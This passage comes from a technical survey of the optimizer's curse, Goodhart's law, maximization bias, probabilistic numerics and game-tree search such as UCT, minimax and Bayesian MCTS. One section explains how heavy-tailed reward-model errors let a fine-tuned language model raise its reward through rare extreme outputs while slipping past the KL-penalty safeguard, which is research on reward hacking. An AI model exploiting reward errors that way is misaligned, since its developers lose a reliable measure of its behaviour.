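Dividing every estimate by the same number doesn't change which of the 100 options comes first. The division matters when the agent compares its top option with something outside the list, such as a safe alternative worth 2. The agent in the second row would reject that alternative and lose 0.88 on average.

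If some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can also change the ranking. With true values distributed as before, an estimate of 4 with an error spread of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 3 with an error spread of 1 shrinks to 1.5. A planner that compares raw scores will therefore tend to favour the options with the least reliable estimates.

### Maximization bias

A planner that learns its evaluation function from experience can train this bias into it. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it moves the estimate towards

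$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The maximum picks out the highest estimate, which is too high on average. That inflated figure then feeds into the estimate for the earlier state, which feeds into the one before it.

If ten actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 9/11, or 0.82, on average. It can also be too high when the errors aren't random or independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if $m$ equally good actions have errors that sum to zero, with a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For example, if three actions are overrated by 1 and a fourth is underrated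 by 3, the mean square is 3 and the highest estimate is too high by exactly 1.

They also found the bias in DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari video games. Its value estimates were consistently higher than the rewards it went on to earn, sometimes vastly so. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

Their remedy uses one set of estimates to select the action and another to score it, so that an error that gets an action selected doesn't also inflate its score. Training this way brought the estimates much closer to the truth and raised scores on several games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial because the second set came from an older copy of the same network. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) points out that fully separate estimates put the best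 action's value too low. They score the selected action fairly, but that action is sometimes not the best one.

### What happens inside a tree

In a search tree, the bias depends on who makes each choice. Suppose a program has three moves with three continuations each, all nine resulting positions are worth 0, and the evaluation function has independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. If the program makes both choices, as a route planner does, it picks the highest of the nine scores, which averages about 1.5. If an opponent makes the second choice, minimax takes the lowest score for each move, which averages −0.85. It then takes the highest of those three, which averages −0.22, so alternating between the two players cancels most of the bias.

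It still leaves a distortion between moves that allow different numbers of replies. A move that allows ten replies would average −1.54, compared with −0.85 for a move that allows three, because the lowest of ten noisy scores is, on average, lower than the lowest of three. Minimax with independent errors therefore favors moves that limit the opponent's replies, even when limiting them has no real benefit.

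Minimax can also undervalue a position, because it passes static values up the tree instead of dynamic ones. Suppose two moves will be available later, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being a win. Minimax rates the position at 50 per cent, but the dynamic value is 75 per cent, the chance that at least one of the moves wins. *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players* criticizes minimax on these grounds, because a player further down the tree can search past the original horizon.

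Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, address both problems by modelling the uncertainty in each leaf score instead of treating the scores as exact. The program then passes whole probability distributions up the tree. Let $F_i(x)$ be the probability that move $i$ is worth at most $x$. The best move is worth at most $x$ only if every move is, so for independent values

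$$F_{\max}(x) = \prod_i F_i(x), \qquad F_{\min}(x) = 1-\prod_i\bigl(1-F_i(x)\bigr)$$

The program uses the first formula on its own turns and the second on the opponent's. At the root, it can compare average values and use the overlap between the distributions to help decide where to search next.

This takes more computation than minimax. The evaluation function has to supply a distribution of errors, every node has to combine whole distributions, and a leaf that alpha-beta would skip can still change the result. Independence is a harder problem because different move orders in chess and Othello often lead to the same position, so neighbouring branches share leaves and their values are correlated. Baum and Smith proved in *Propagating Distributions up Directed Acyclic Graphs* that the exact calculation is then #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic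 puzzle. Their exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, so they suggest a fast approximation.

*Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Tesauro et al., 2010) approximated the distributions as normal to keep the computation manageable, and its method clearly outperformed UCT on artificial trees with known values. The approximation does not correct for systematic errors in the evaluation function. If ten moves each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, the formula for independent values gives the position a 99.9 per cent chance, but the correct figure is still 50 per cent if all ten scores depend on the same doubtful judgement.

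### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples below apply them to a delivery planner that looks for the quickest route.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
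|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a high error | The route with the shortest estimate is partly the one with the luckiest estimate |
| Extremal | The best-scoring options lie outside the range where the score was accurate | The estimates fit ordinary streets, and the planner picks a farm track |
| Causal | Acting on the score breaks its link with the goal | The planner sends every driver down the same quiet street and jams it |
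| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the score | Residents report false accidents to keep drivers away |

The optimizer's curse is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as a measure equal to the goal plus noise. The equation is the same whether the noise comes from misjudging the right objective or from using a slightly wrong one, so a single disappointing choice isn't enough to tell which error caused it.

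Bayes' rule seems to solve the regressional variant completely. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example where it works extremely well. True values have a spread of 1, and each score is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal probability. A score of 10.2 almost certainly means a value of 0.2, and a score of −8.5 almost certainly means a value of 1.5. Bayes' rule therefore ranks the lower-scoring option first and removes nearly all the noise.

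However, they name two conditions. The agent must have enough compute for the calculation, and its prior must include the real situation as a possibility. The second condition is especially doubtful for the extremal variant, because the agent is using its prior to find faults in options that a search selected for scoring well under that same prior. Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. If so, a planner that has dealt with the regressional variant may simply not have searched hard enough to encounter the others.

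### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors are normally distributed, the curse makes an agent overestimate the value of its choice, but searching more still improves that choice. If the agent in the first example looked at 10,000 options instead of 100, the true value of its choice would rise from 1.77 to 2.72. Whether more searching helps depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

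An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and spread 1. The last column uses errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where the probability of a very large error falls roughly as $1/x^3$:

| Observed score | Expected true value, normal error of spread 1 | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
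|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely comes from a value of 5 and an error of 5, because a value or an error of 10 alone would be far less likely. If errors are heavy-tailed, a high score most likely comes from one huge error. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99, so the score provides almost no information about the true value.

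*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. Suppose the error is independent of the true value, is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true value of options scoring above it approaches the average for all options, so in the limit selecting is no better than choosing at random. If the independent error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without bound.

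When developers train a language model to score well with a learned reward model, they usually add a safeguard: a penalty on how far its output probabilities move from the original model's. This penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. If one in a thousand of the new model's outputs scores 10,000, the average score rises by about 10 while the other outputs barely change. Rarer outputs with more extreme scores can produce the same gain with almost no penalty, and the average output may be no better.

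The independence assumption matters as much as the tail. In one of their examples, options with true values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2, and all other options have no error. A score of 6 requires either a true value of 6, which is six standard deviations from the mean, or a true value near 1 plus an error of about 5, which is only two and a half. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1 (Kwa and colleagues give 0, apparently by mistake). Very strong selection therefore yields no further gain, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value.

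Selection can also do harm when the error depends on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case where the largest errors tend to accompany the lowest true values. As selection gets stronger, the average true value falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the usual advice that lighter tails are safer. But if the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, the average true value keeps rising with stronger selection, whatever the correlation between them.

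*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for how strongly an agent can safely select when errors are heavy-tailed and independent. A score with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal is safe for picking out the top 14 per cent of options, but picking out the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is one reason for proposals such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options instead of taking the one with the highest score.

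A game program's value output lies between −1 and +1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but this offers less protection than it seems to. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest kind of selection, which generates $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The result depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, so squeezing a heavy-tailed score into a fixed range without changing the ranking would not change which candidate is chosen. With 64 candidates, almost half the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores, so scoring errors confined to that 1 per cent can ruin the choice while barely affecting average accuracy.

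Testing may not reveal the fault either. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, strongly heavy-tailed errors made the true value rise and then fall as candidates were added. With a much milder tail, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. On real language-model answers, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that the reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had found that strong optimisation against reward models makes results worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the error and the true value are not independent.

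### Shared errors and good priors

The worked example may exaggerate the problem, because it gives each option an independent error. An error shared by all the options doesn't affect which one is chosen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant, which ranks everything correctly. In the example with 100 options, if three quarters of the error variance is shared, the top option is overrated by 0.56 on average instead of 1.77, and its true value rises to 2.24.

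All the options the agent is comparing have to share the error. If an evaluation function overrates only one family of positions, the search will favor that family. A planner that compares similar moves in similar positions is therefore less prone to the curse than one that compares very different plans.

A well-founded prior can help too. The agent that expected 2.80 and got 1.12 would overestimate its choices by 1.68 on average. If it learned the true value of each choice, about ten decisions would be enough to show that it should shrink its estimates more. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a Bayesian correction in simulations and on real data at Meta. The correction removed more of the bias than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

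But the feedback has to come from outside the model that made the choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the common practice of using a model fitted to past data to estimate how much a new decision policy will gain. Reported gains were around 60 per cent when the true effect was zero. Accurate and well-calibrated models, randomised data, a correctly specified model family and separate samples for fitting and evaluation did not prevent this, even in combination. A planner faces the same problem when it uses its own evaluation function to report how good its chosen plan is.

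## Treating unfinished computation as statistical inference

A planner needs an estimate of the likely error in its unfinished calculations to correct its scores or decide when to stop. Numerical analysis has the same problem in a simpler form. A computer that integrates a function can evaluate it at only finitely many points, so its answer contains an error of unknown size. Probabilistic numerics treats numerical methods as statistical estimators. The exact answer is the unknown quantity, the intermediate results are the data, and the output is a probability distribution over the exact answer.

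Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, trace the idea to Henri Poincaré, who used a probability distribution over functions in 1896 to estimate values between known points. By 1972, the British mathematician Mike Larkin had taken the main step of making the whole distribution the output of the calculation. Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan developed the statistical case for this approach around 1990.

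Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, turned these ideas into a research programme. They collected results showing that standard methods for integration, linear equations, optimisation and differential equations give the same answer as Bayesian inference under some prior. But many priors lead to the same answer with different error bars, so the choice of method doesn't determine how uncertain we should be about the answer.

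### An integral with ten intervals

Suppose a program has to integrate a function from 0 to 1 and can evaluate it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Its prior for the function is Brownian motion, a continuous but jagged random path. The change over a stretch of length $t$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $t$, and changes over separate stretches are independent.

Between two evaluation points, or nodes, the expected path is the straight line joining the two values. The expected integral is therefore the area under those lines, which is the trapezoid rule taught in schools. The uncertainty comes from how far the path might stray from the lines. In a gap of width $h$, the deviations at distances $s$ and $t$ from the left end have covariance $\min(s,t) - st/h$, so the variance of the area is

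$$\int_0^h\!\!\int_0^h \left(\min(s,t) - \frac{st}{h}\right) ds\,dt = \frac{h^3}{3} - \frac{h^3}{4} = \frac{h^3}{12}$$

With $n$ equal gaps, $h = 1/n$ and the variances add up to $1/(12n^2)$. The stated standard deviation is therefore $1/(n\sqrt{12})$, or 0.029 for ten gaps.

The first function is $x^2$. The second is $x^2$ plus a triangular bump of height 10 and width 0.05, centred on 0.45, where it contains no nodes.

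| Function | Estimate | True integral | Error | Stated deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.0017 | 0.029 |
| $x^2$ plus bump | 0.335 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.029 |

On the first function, the method is badly underconfident, since the stated deviation is 17 times the error. With 100 gaps the ratio would be 173, because the error falls as $1/n^2$ and the stated deviation only as $1/n$. On the second function, the error is more than eight times the stated deviation.

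The stated deviation is the same in both rows because its formula contains the node positions and the prior, but not the values the program found. *Probabilistic Integration* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is convenient because a program can calculate the uncertainty in advance, but it also makes the uncertainty only as good as the prior. Here the prior almost rules out the bump. Under the prior, the function should stray from the straight line by about 0.16 halfway between two nodes, but the bump strays by 63 times as much.

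Learning the prior's scale from the data improves the stated deviation for $x^2$ but makes it worse for the second function. If a function changes little from node to node, the program can assume a less jagged path. Here the usual estimate of the scale reduces the stated deviation to 0.0105 for both functions, because the bump doesn't affect the values at the nodes. The error for the second function is then nearly 24 stated deviations.

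The error bars can also make a program stop too late or too early. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes using such uncertainty to refine a grid until the variance falls below a tolerance. If the program stops once the stated deviation is below 0.01, it uses 29 gaps for every function, though five would be enough for $x^2$. With the bump, 29 gaps still leave an error of 0.07, because one node now lands near the tip and the trapezoid rule overestimates the bump's area.

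Hennig, Osborne and Girolami compared the jagged prior with one that assumes a very smooth function. The smooth prior gave faster convergence and more realistic error bars on a smooth function, but it was strongly overconfident on a jagged one. They note that a computer has an advantage over most statisticians because it has the code that defines the function and can sometimes check an assumption such as smoothness directly. A chess program has the rules of chess, but it can't use them to check as easily whether a single refutation is hidden among the moves it hasn't examined.

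When the assumptions hold, the gains can be large. One of their tests used a 19-dimensional integral from an astronomical model of a star with two planets. A method that assumed the function was smooth and positive, and chose each new point to reduce its uncertainty, reached a given precision far sooner than random sampling, even counting the time it spent choosing points.

### Chains of computations

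Most programs do more than compute one integral. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami describe an autonomous machine that integrates to estimate the state of its surroundings, optimises to fit a model, solves differential equations to predict what each action would do, and picks an action. Normally each step passes a single number to the next, which treats it as exact. If each step passed on a distribution instead, the machine could identify which step contributed most of the final error and spend its computing time there.

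Suppose three steps contribute independent errors to a predicted arrival time, with standard deviations of 5, 1 and 1 minutes. The total error then has a standard deviation of 5.2 minutes. Eliminating one of the small errors would reduce it only to 5.1, while halving the large one would reduce it to 2.9. A program that doesn't estimate how much each step adds to the total error may compute the second and third steps to many decimal places for almost no benefit.

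This is another use of the value of computation, with the error bars serving as the program's beliefs. It works only if every step's error bars are calibrated while the program is running. If the first step's deviation is wrongly reported as 0.5 minutes, the program will spend its time on the other two steps. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) called the scheme a distant application. In *ProbNum*, Wenger, Krämer and colleagues (2021) described their software library of probabilistic methods as an initial step towards it.

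### How well calibrated the methods are

*Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne, 2025) studies BayesCG, a method that solves a system of linear equations $Ax = b$ for the unknown $x$ and is known to be poorly calibrated. The standard conjugate gradient method improves its estimate of $x$ in steps, choosing the direction of each step from the remaining mismatch in the equations. BayesCG takes the same steps and puts a normal distribution around the estimate.

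BayesCG calculates this distribution as if the directions did not depend on $x$, but they do, because they depend on $b$. Choosing computations in response to earlier results would do no harm if the distribution accounted for all the information used to make the choice. Here, the choice uses all of $b$, but the distribution accounts for only one number per step. A search program could make a similar mistake if a policy network guided it and its error bars didn't account for what the network had learned.

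An earlier repair ran some extra steps and used them to set the width of the distribution. The width came out about right, but Vyas and colleagues point out that the result still isn't calibrated. For a system with 100 unknowns after ten steps, a calibrated method's squared error, measured in units of the stated uncertainty, would average 90 and vary from problem to problem with a standard deviation of about 13. In the ideal version of the repaired method, it is exactly 90 every time, without the variation a normal distribution predicts.

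Their own repair uses the extra steps to find a better answer and then deliberately adds random error of the stated size. The added error makes the answer less accurate, but they argue that a calibrated answer can be more useful than a somewhat better one when later calculations depend on its error bars. Their proof of calibration assumes that the extra steps run to the end, by which point the program has solved the equations exactly. In practice the program stops sooner, and its distribution then implies that there is no error in the directions it never reached.

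*Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) gives a more direct measurement by testing calibration on 200 random problems. In each, the method has to reconstruct two hidden sources on a 31 by 31 grid. The method scales its uncertainty to match the average squared error, but it was still slightly overconfident in the interior, where the sources were active, and its intervals were wider than necessary across most of the grid. Some of that uncertainty comes from sparse measurements, so more computing would not remove it. But the integration example shows the same mixture of overconfidence and excess caution in a stronger form, and an average over the whole grid would hide the mixture here.

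### Beliefs about a game tree

In a game tree, the unknown quantity is a position's value under best play, and the data are the results of playouts. Hennig, Stern and Graepel (2010), in *Coherent Inference on Optimal Play in Game Trees*, start from the observation that wins tend to cluster. A single move usually changes a position only a little, so a position's value helps predict the values of its neighbours.

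Their model gives every position a hidden score that measures how far ahead one player is under random play. The score after a move equals the score before it plus a normal step with standard deviation 1, and the player wins if the final score is positive. The score therefore follows a random walk during a random playout. From a score of $g$ with $\ell$ moves left, the player wins with probability $\Phi(g/\sqrt{\ell})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 2 gives a 69 per cent chance of winning with 16 moves left and 84 per cent with four left.

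Each playout updates beliefs about the position where it started, the positions above it and, through them, its siblings. If the parent position's score has a standard deviation of 1, evidence that raises the estimate for one move by 1 also raises the estimate for each alternative by 0.5. In UCT, a playout through one move doesn't change the averages of the alternatives.

The score describes random play, so the program infers the value under best play by adding the improvement that the two players' best choices would make from there on. Under the model, the distribution of that improvement depends only on the number of moves left and the number of options at each turn. The program can therefore approximate the distribution before the search begins. For a tree the size of Go's, this approximation took about two minutes.

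To test whether real games fit this model, Hennig, Stern and Graepel followed one random game of 9×9 Go for 71 moves and ran 1,000 playouts from every legal move at each step. The scores of sibling moves were very close to normally distributed. With smarter playouts, like those of strong programs of the time, the fit was still quite good but the tails were heavier, so moves that change the score drastically, which are the most important for a planner to find, were more common than the model predicts. One random game is also a small sample, and its positions may differ from those in serious play.

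They also ran the method on 500 artificial trees, 18 moves deep with two options per move, that followed the model exactly. As the search proceeded, the probability it assigned to the true values rose and then levelled off, since wins and losses alone can't determine an exact score. On 500 trees built by a different rule, it was wrong slightly more often about whether a position was won or lost. The method was rarely much better than plain UCT at finding good moves, but they intended it mainly as a source of training data for evaluation functions, which can learn more from a probability distribution than from a single score.

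The Bayesian version of MCTS that Tesauro and colleagues built in the same year makes the opposite assumption, that the leaves are unrelated. Each leaf starts with a prior over its winning rate, playouts update it, and the program passes the distributions up the tree. It then chooses the move $i$ with the highest value of

$$\mu_i + \sigma_i\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations through the position, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the program's belief about the move. This bonus can differ a lot from UCT's, because a move with many visits may still be uncertain if it allows many replies.

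They counted how many simulations each method needed before the average loss from its chosen move fell to 0.01. The prior treated all winning rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. That was correct for one set of trees but not for the other, where the true rates clustered around 0.5.

| Depth | Moves per position | UCT, prior correct | Bayesian, prior correct | UCT, prior wrong | Bayesian, prior wrong |
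|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 480 | 290 | 1,990 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 20 | 13,390 | 3,090 | 49,210 | 15,650 |
| 4 | 5 | 7,330 | 2,670 | 25,170 | 11,720 |
| 5 | 5 | over 1,000,000 | 8,330 | 78,890 | 33,900 |

UCT doesn't use the prior, so its results differ between the two columns only because the trees differ. The Bayesian method needed fewer simulations throughout, even with the wrong prior. But that prior had a standard deviation of 0.29 when the true one was 0.1, so the program started out too uncertain, which is the safer error. The experiment didn't test a prior that was too narrow, which is what caused the problem in the integration example.

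Part of the advantage came from better estimates and part from better choices of what to simulate. When Tesauro and colleagues let UCT choose the simulations and used the Bayesian estimates only to pick the final move, the results were substantially worse than with the full method. The normal approximation overstated the uncertainty in lopsided cases, yet it beat an almost exact calculation in shallow trees. Tesauro and colleagues argue that the overstatement helped by making the program explore more.

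The method needs more computation per simulation than UCT. In the deepest trees it ran about an eighth as many simulations per second, although the gap would shrink to less than a factor of two if each playout took a tenth of a millisecond, as in 9×9 Go. Correlation between positions was the harder problem. When Tesauro and colleagues tried crude corrections for it in Go, such as using one correlation coefficient for the whole game, the method had no advantage over UCT.

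### Logical induction

Good's dynamic probability allows beliefs to change through thought alone, but it leaves open which probabilities to hold before the thinking is done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that covers every statement in a formal mathematical language. In its imagined market, a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one.

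A trader is a program that places bets each day and whose running time is at most polynomial in the number of days. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. Each day the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders and finds prices at which the combination can make almost no money.

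Many guarantees follow from this one condition, usually because a trader could make unlimited profit from a reasoner that violated them. For example, every probability must eventually converge. If the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle for ever. By similar arguments, the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the probability that a given late digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent. The reasoner also learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before anyone proves the individual cases.

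None of this helps at a fixed deadline, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profits. A reasoner can lose any finite amount and still satisfy it. A reasoner that meets the criterion would still meet it if its probabilities for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, since a trader can gain only a finite amount from those days.

No general formula for how long to wait can fix this either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable statement, a day after which the statement's probability would stay above 99 per cent, and could do the same for every other level short of certainty. That program could then determine whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the probability was ever at or below one of these levels after the calculated day. Only an unprovable statement would fail this check, and every unprovable statement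 would eventually fail it, because the criterion keeps its probability from approaching 1. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, which is impossible because no program can decide provability for every statement in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs.

Chess has finitely many positions, so this result doesn't rule out a waiting time for chess, but the theory doesn't provide a useful one. The algorithm is also very slow and can't choose which calculations to do next. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A planner that has to move in ten seconds still needs a prior suited to its problem.

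## Experiments on chess positions and artificial games

Testing whether a planner is overconfident requires knowing who wins with correct play, which is unknown for most chess positions. Some researchers therefore use real positions where an exhaustive search can prove that one side has a short forced win. Others invent games whose construction determines the winner from every position. Both groups can then compare the planner's estimate with the truth and see how the difference changes as the planner searches more.

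### Search traps in chess

By 2010, UCT had transformed computer Go but had made little progress in chess. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) attributes much of the difference to search traps. A player is at risk if some legal move would give the opponent a forced win. If that win takes $k$ moves, the position after the bad move is a level-$k$ trap. The formal definition counts only the winner's moves, but the experiments evidently count both sides' moves (plies), since a minimax search of depth $k+1$ is enough to find the trap. In a level-5 trap, the opponent wins with three moves, whatever the player's two replies.

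They looked for traps in 200 grandmaster games and 200 semi-random games, in which each move was random with probability 1/3 and otherwise followed GNU Chess's evaluation function. They checked the games at plies 15, 31, 47 and 63, mostly for traps up to level 5. At ply 47, about 12 per cent of the grandmaster positions and 15 per cent of the semi-random ones contained at least one trap, meaning that a player could have blundered into a quick loss, whether or not anyone did. Such abrupt losses are very unlikely in Go, where territory across the whole board decides the game.

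They then took one chess position for each trap level and gave UCT about as many nodes as minimax needs to find the trap. On their scale, +1 is a certain win and −1 is a certain loss, so the correct value for every trap move is −1.

| Trap level | UCT's preferred move | Minimax's preferred move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
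| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below its preferred move in all four positions, so it would have avoided these traps, but it underestimated how bad they were. At level 5, it rated a forced loss only 0.01 below its preferred move, or half a percentage point of winning probability. Ramanujan and colleagues infer that UCT will have even more trouble with moves that lose material without losing the game at once. That seems likely, but four positions are too few to show how often it happens.

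Such "soft traps" are common. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), which the same three researchers first presented in 2010, compared two-ply and eight-ply searches on 50 grandmaster games. In 52 per cent of the games, the two searches disagreed significantly at least once about the value of the best move.

To test whether UCT misjudged the traps because it rarely visited them, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the trap position itself, so that every simulation passed through it. UCT soon found the win in the level-3 trap, and its estimate fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7, the estimate typically stayed above −0.15 even when UCT made ten times as many visits as the number of nodes minimax needed. Some runs on the level-7 trap found the win after about five times minimax's effort, but several others failed. So running more simulations through a rarely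 visited move may not be enough to correct its estimate, because the simulations also have to reach the refutation, the sequence of replies that proves the move bad.

### Why the extra simulations missed the refutation

Most of the simulations went too deep. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70 per cent of its time on positions more than five plies down, although the whole proof lay within the first five. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95 per cent of its time below the proof, sometimes as far as 20 plies down.

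Suppose each position has 30 legal moves and the opponent has only one winning move at each of its three turns. A random line of play then follows the refutation with probability 1/27,000. Nearly all other lines lead to ordinary results, and UCT averages over them, so the trap looks like a normal position with a very rare bad outcome. A minimax search that goes deep enough cannot miss the refutation, because it either examines each line or proves that the line can't change the result.

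Averaging also makes a program slow to change its mind after it finds the refutation. If a move has an average of $v$ after $n$ visits and every later simulation is a loss, it takes another

$$n\,\frac{v-t}{1+t}$$

simulations to bring the average down to $t$. A move that averages 0 after 10,000 visits needs about 23,000 straight losses to reach −0.7.

Ramanujan and colleagues measured this delay on artificial trees 20 levels deep with two moves per position. One first move led to a forced win and the other to a forced loss, but the losing side of the tree had the better average. When both winning plans lay near the root, UCT settled on the correct value after 36 simulations if its first samples favoured the right move and after 148 if they didn't. When the opponent's plan lay deep in the tree, it took 560 simulations after a lucky start and 3,800 after an unlucky one. An unlucky start therefore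 adds more delay when the refutation is harder to find. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest looking for a better rule than averaging, but warn that simple minimaxing tends to be very brittle.

The weakness of random playouts only partly explains UCT's poor performance at chess. Replacing the playouts with the GNU Chess evaluation function made UCT much stronger. With 100 simulations, it scored 85.5 per cent against the playout version with 10,000. Yet even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search that used the same evaluation function. AlphaZero's later success shows that MCTS can play chess well despite traps, but AlphaZero had a much better evaluation function and a policy network to direct its simulations.

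### UCT's worst case

UCT eventually finds the best move, but it can take extremely long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a tree that has one player and no randomness. At each of $D$ steps, the player either leaves or continues. Leaving at step $d$ gives a reward of $(D-d)/D$, and continuing at every step gives 1. With $D=20$, the reward for leaving falls from 0.95 at the first step to 0.90 at the second and 0 at the last. UCT tries leaving first at every step.

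Until UCT first reaches the end, it estimates a higher value for leaving than for continuing at every node. It therefore continues only when continuing has the larger exploration bonus, which requires that continuing has had fewer visits than leaving. So at least half the visits to each node result in leaving, and the number of visits needed doubles with each step back towards the root. For $D=20$, reaching the end takes about a million simulations.

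After that, the numbers grow much faster. The average for leaving is ahead by at least $1/D$, so the bonus for continuing has to be at least that large. If a node has had $n$ visits and continuing from it has had $m$, the bonus in their version is $\sqrt{2\ln n/m}$, which gives

$$n \ge e^{m/(2D^2)}$$

With $D=20$, about 8,000 visits to one node require 28,000 visits to the node before it. Those require more than $10^{15}$ visits to the node before that. The number of visits required at the next step has more than 800 billion digits, and four steps still remain. Coquelin and Munos also give a figure of $10^{156{,}837}$ rounds for a variant with a larger bonus, but they added the exponents incorrectly. The corrected sum gives no useful bound for that variant, though the result for standard UCT still holds.

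The bonus fails here because the results don't come from a fixed distribution. The average for continuing mostly reflects the early exits UCT has been taking, so it is a poor guide to the best result available. Coquelin and Munos propose a bonus that is large enough near the root to be a true upper limit. With this bonus, the program samples both moves almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if one branch contains only ones and the other only zeros.

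In *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021) ran UCT on this tree with 5,000 simulations and found that it took the first exits even at a depth of ten. But they used a discount factor of 0.95. If this discount applied to UCT's rewards, a reward of 1 after ten steps was worth only about 0.6, and leaving at once was the right choice.

### Lookahead pathology in minimax

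UCT's worst case is only a delay, but in a lookahead pathology, searching more makes decisions worse. Dana Nau and Donald Beal discovered this in minimax around 1980, and Judea Pearl analysed it further in 1983. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), they were trying to explain why minimax values are more reliable than direct evaluations, but found that minimax amplified the evaluation function's errors in their models.

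The standard example is Pearl's game, a regular tree in which chance decides the result at each leaf independently. Suppose there are two moves per position and the player to move is winning in 61.8 per cent of positions, which keeps the proportion the same at every level. The evaluation function calls each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently and at every depth. Passing its verdicts up the tree by minimax gives these error rates at the root:

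| Search depth (plies) | Root value wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 19.3% |
| 6 | 25.4% |

The errors grow because a position is lost only if both moves lead to wins for the opponent. If the program misjudges either resulting position, it evaluates the lost position as a win, so after one ply it gets 19 per cent of lost positions wrong.

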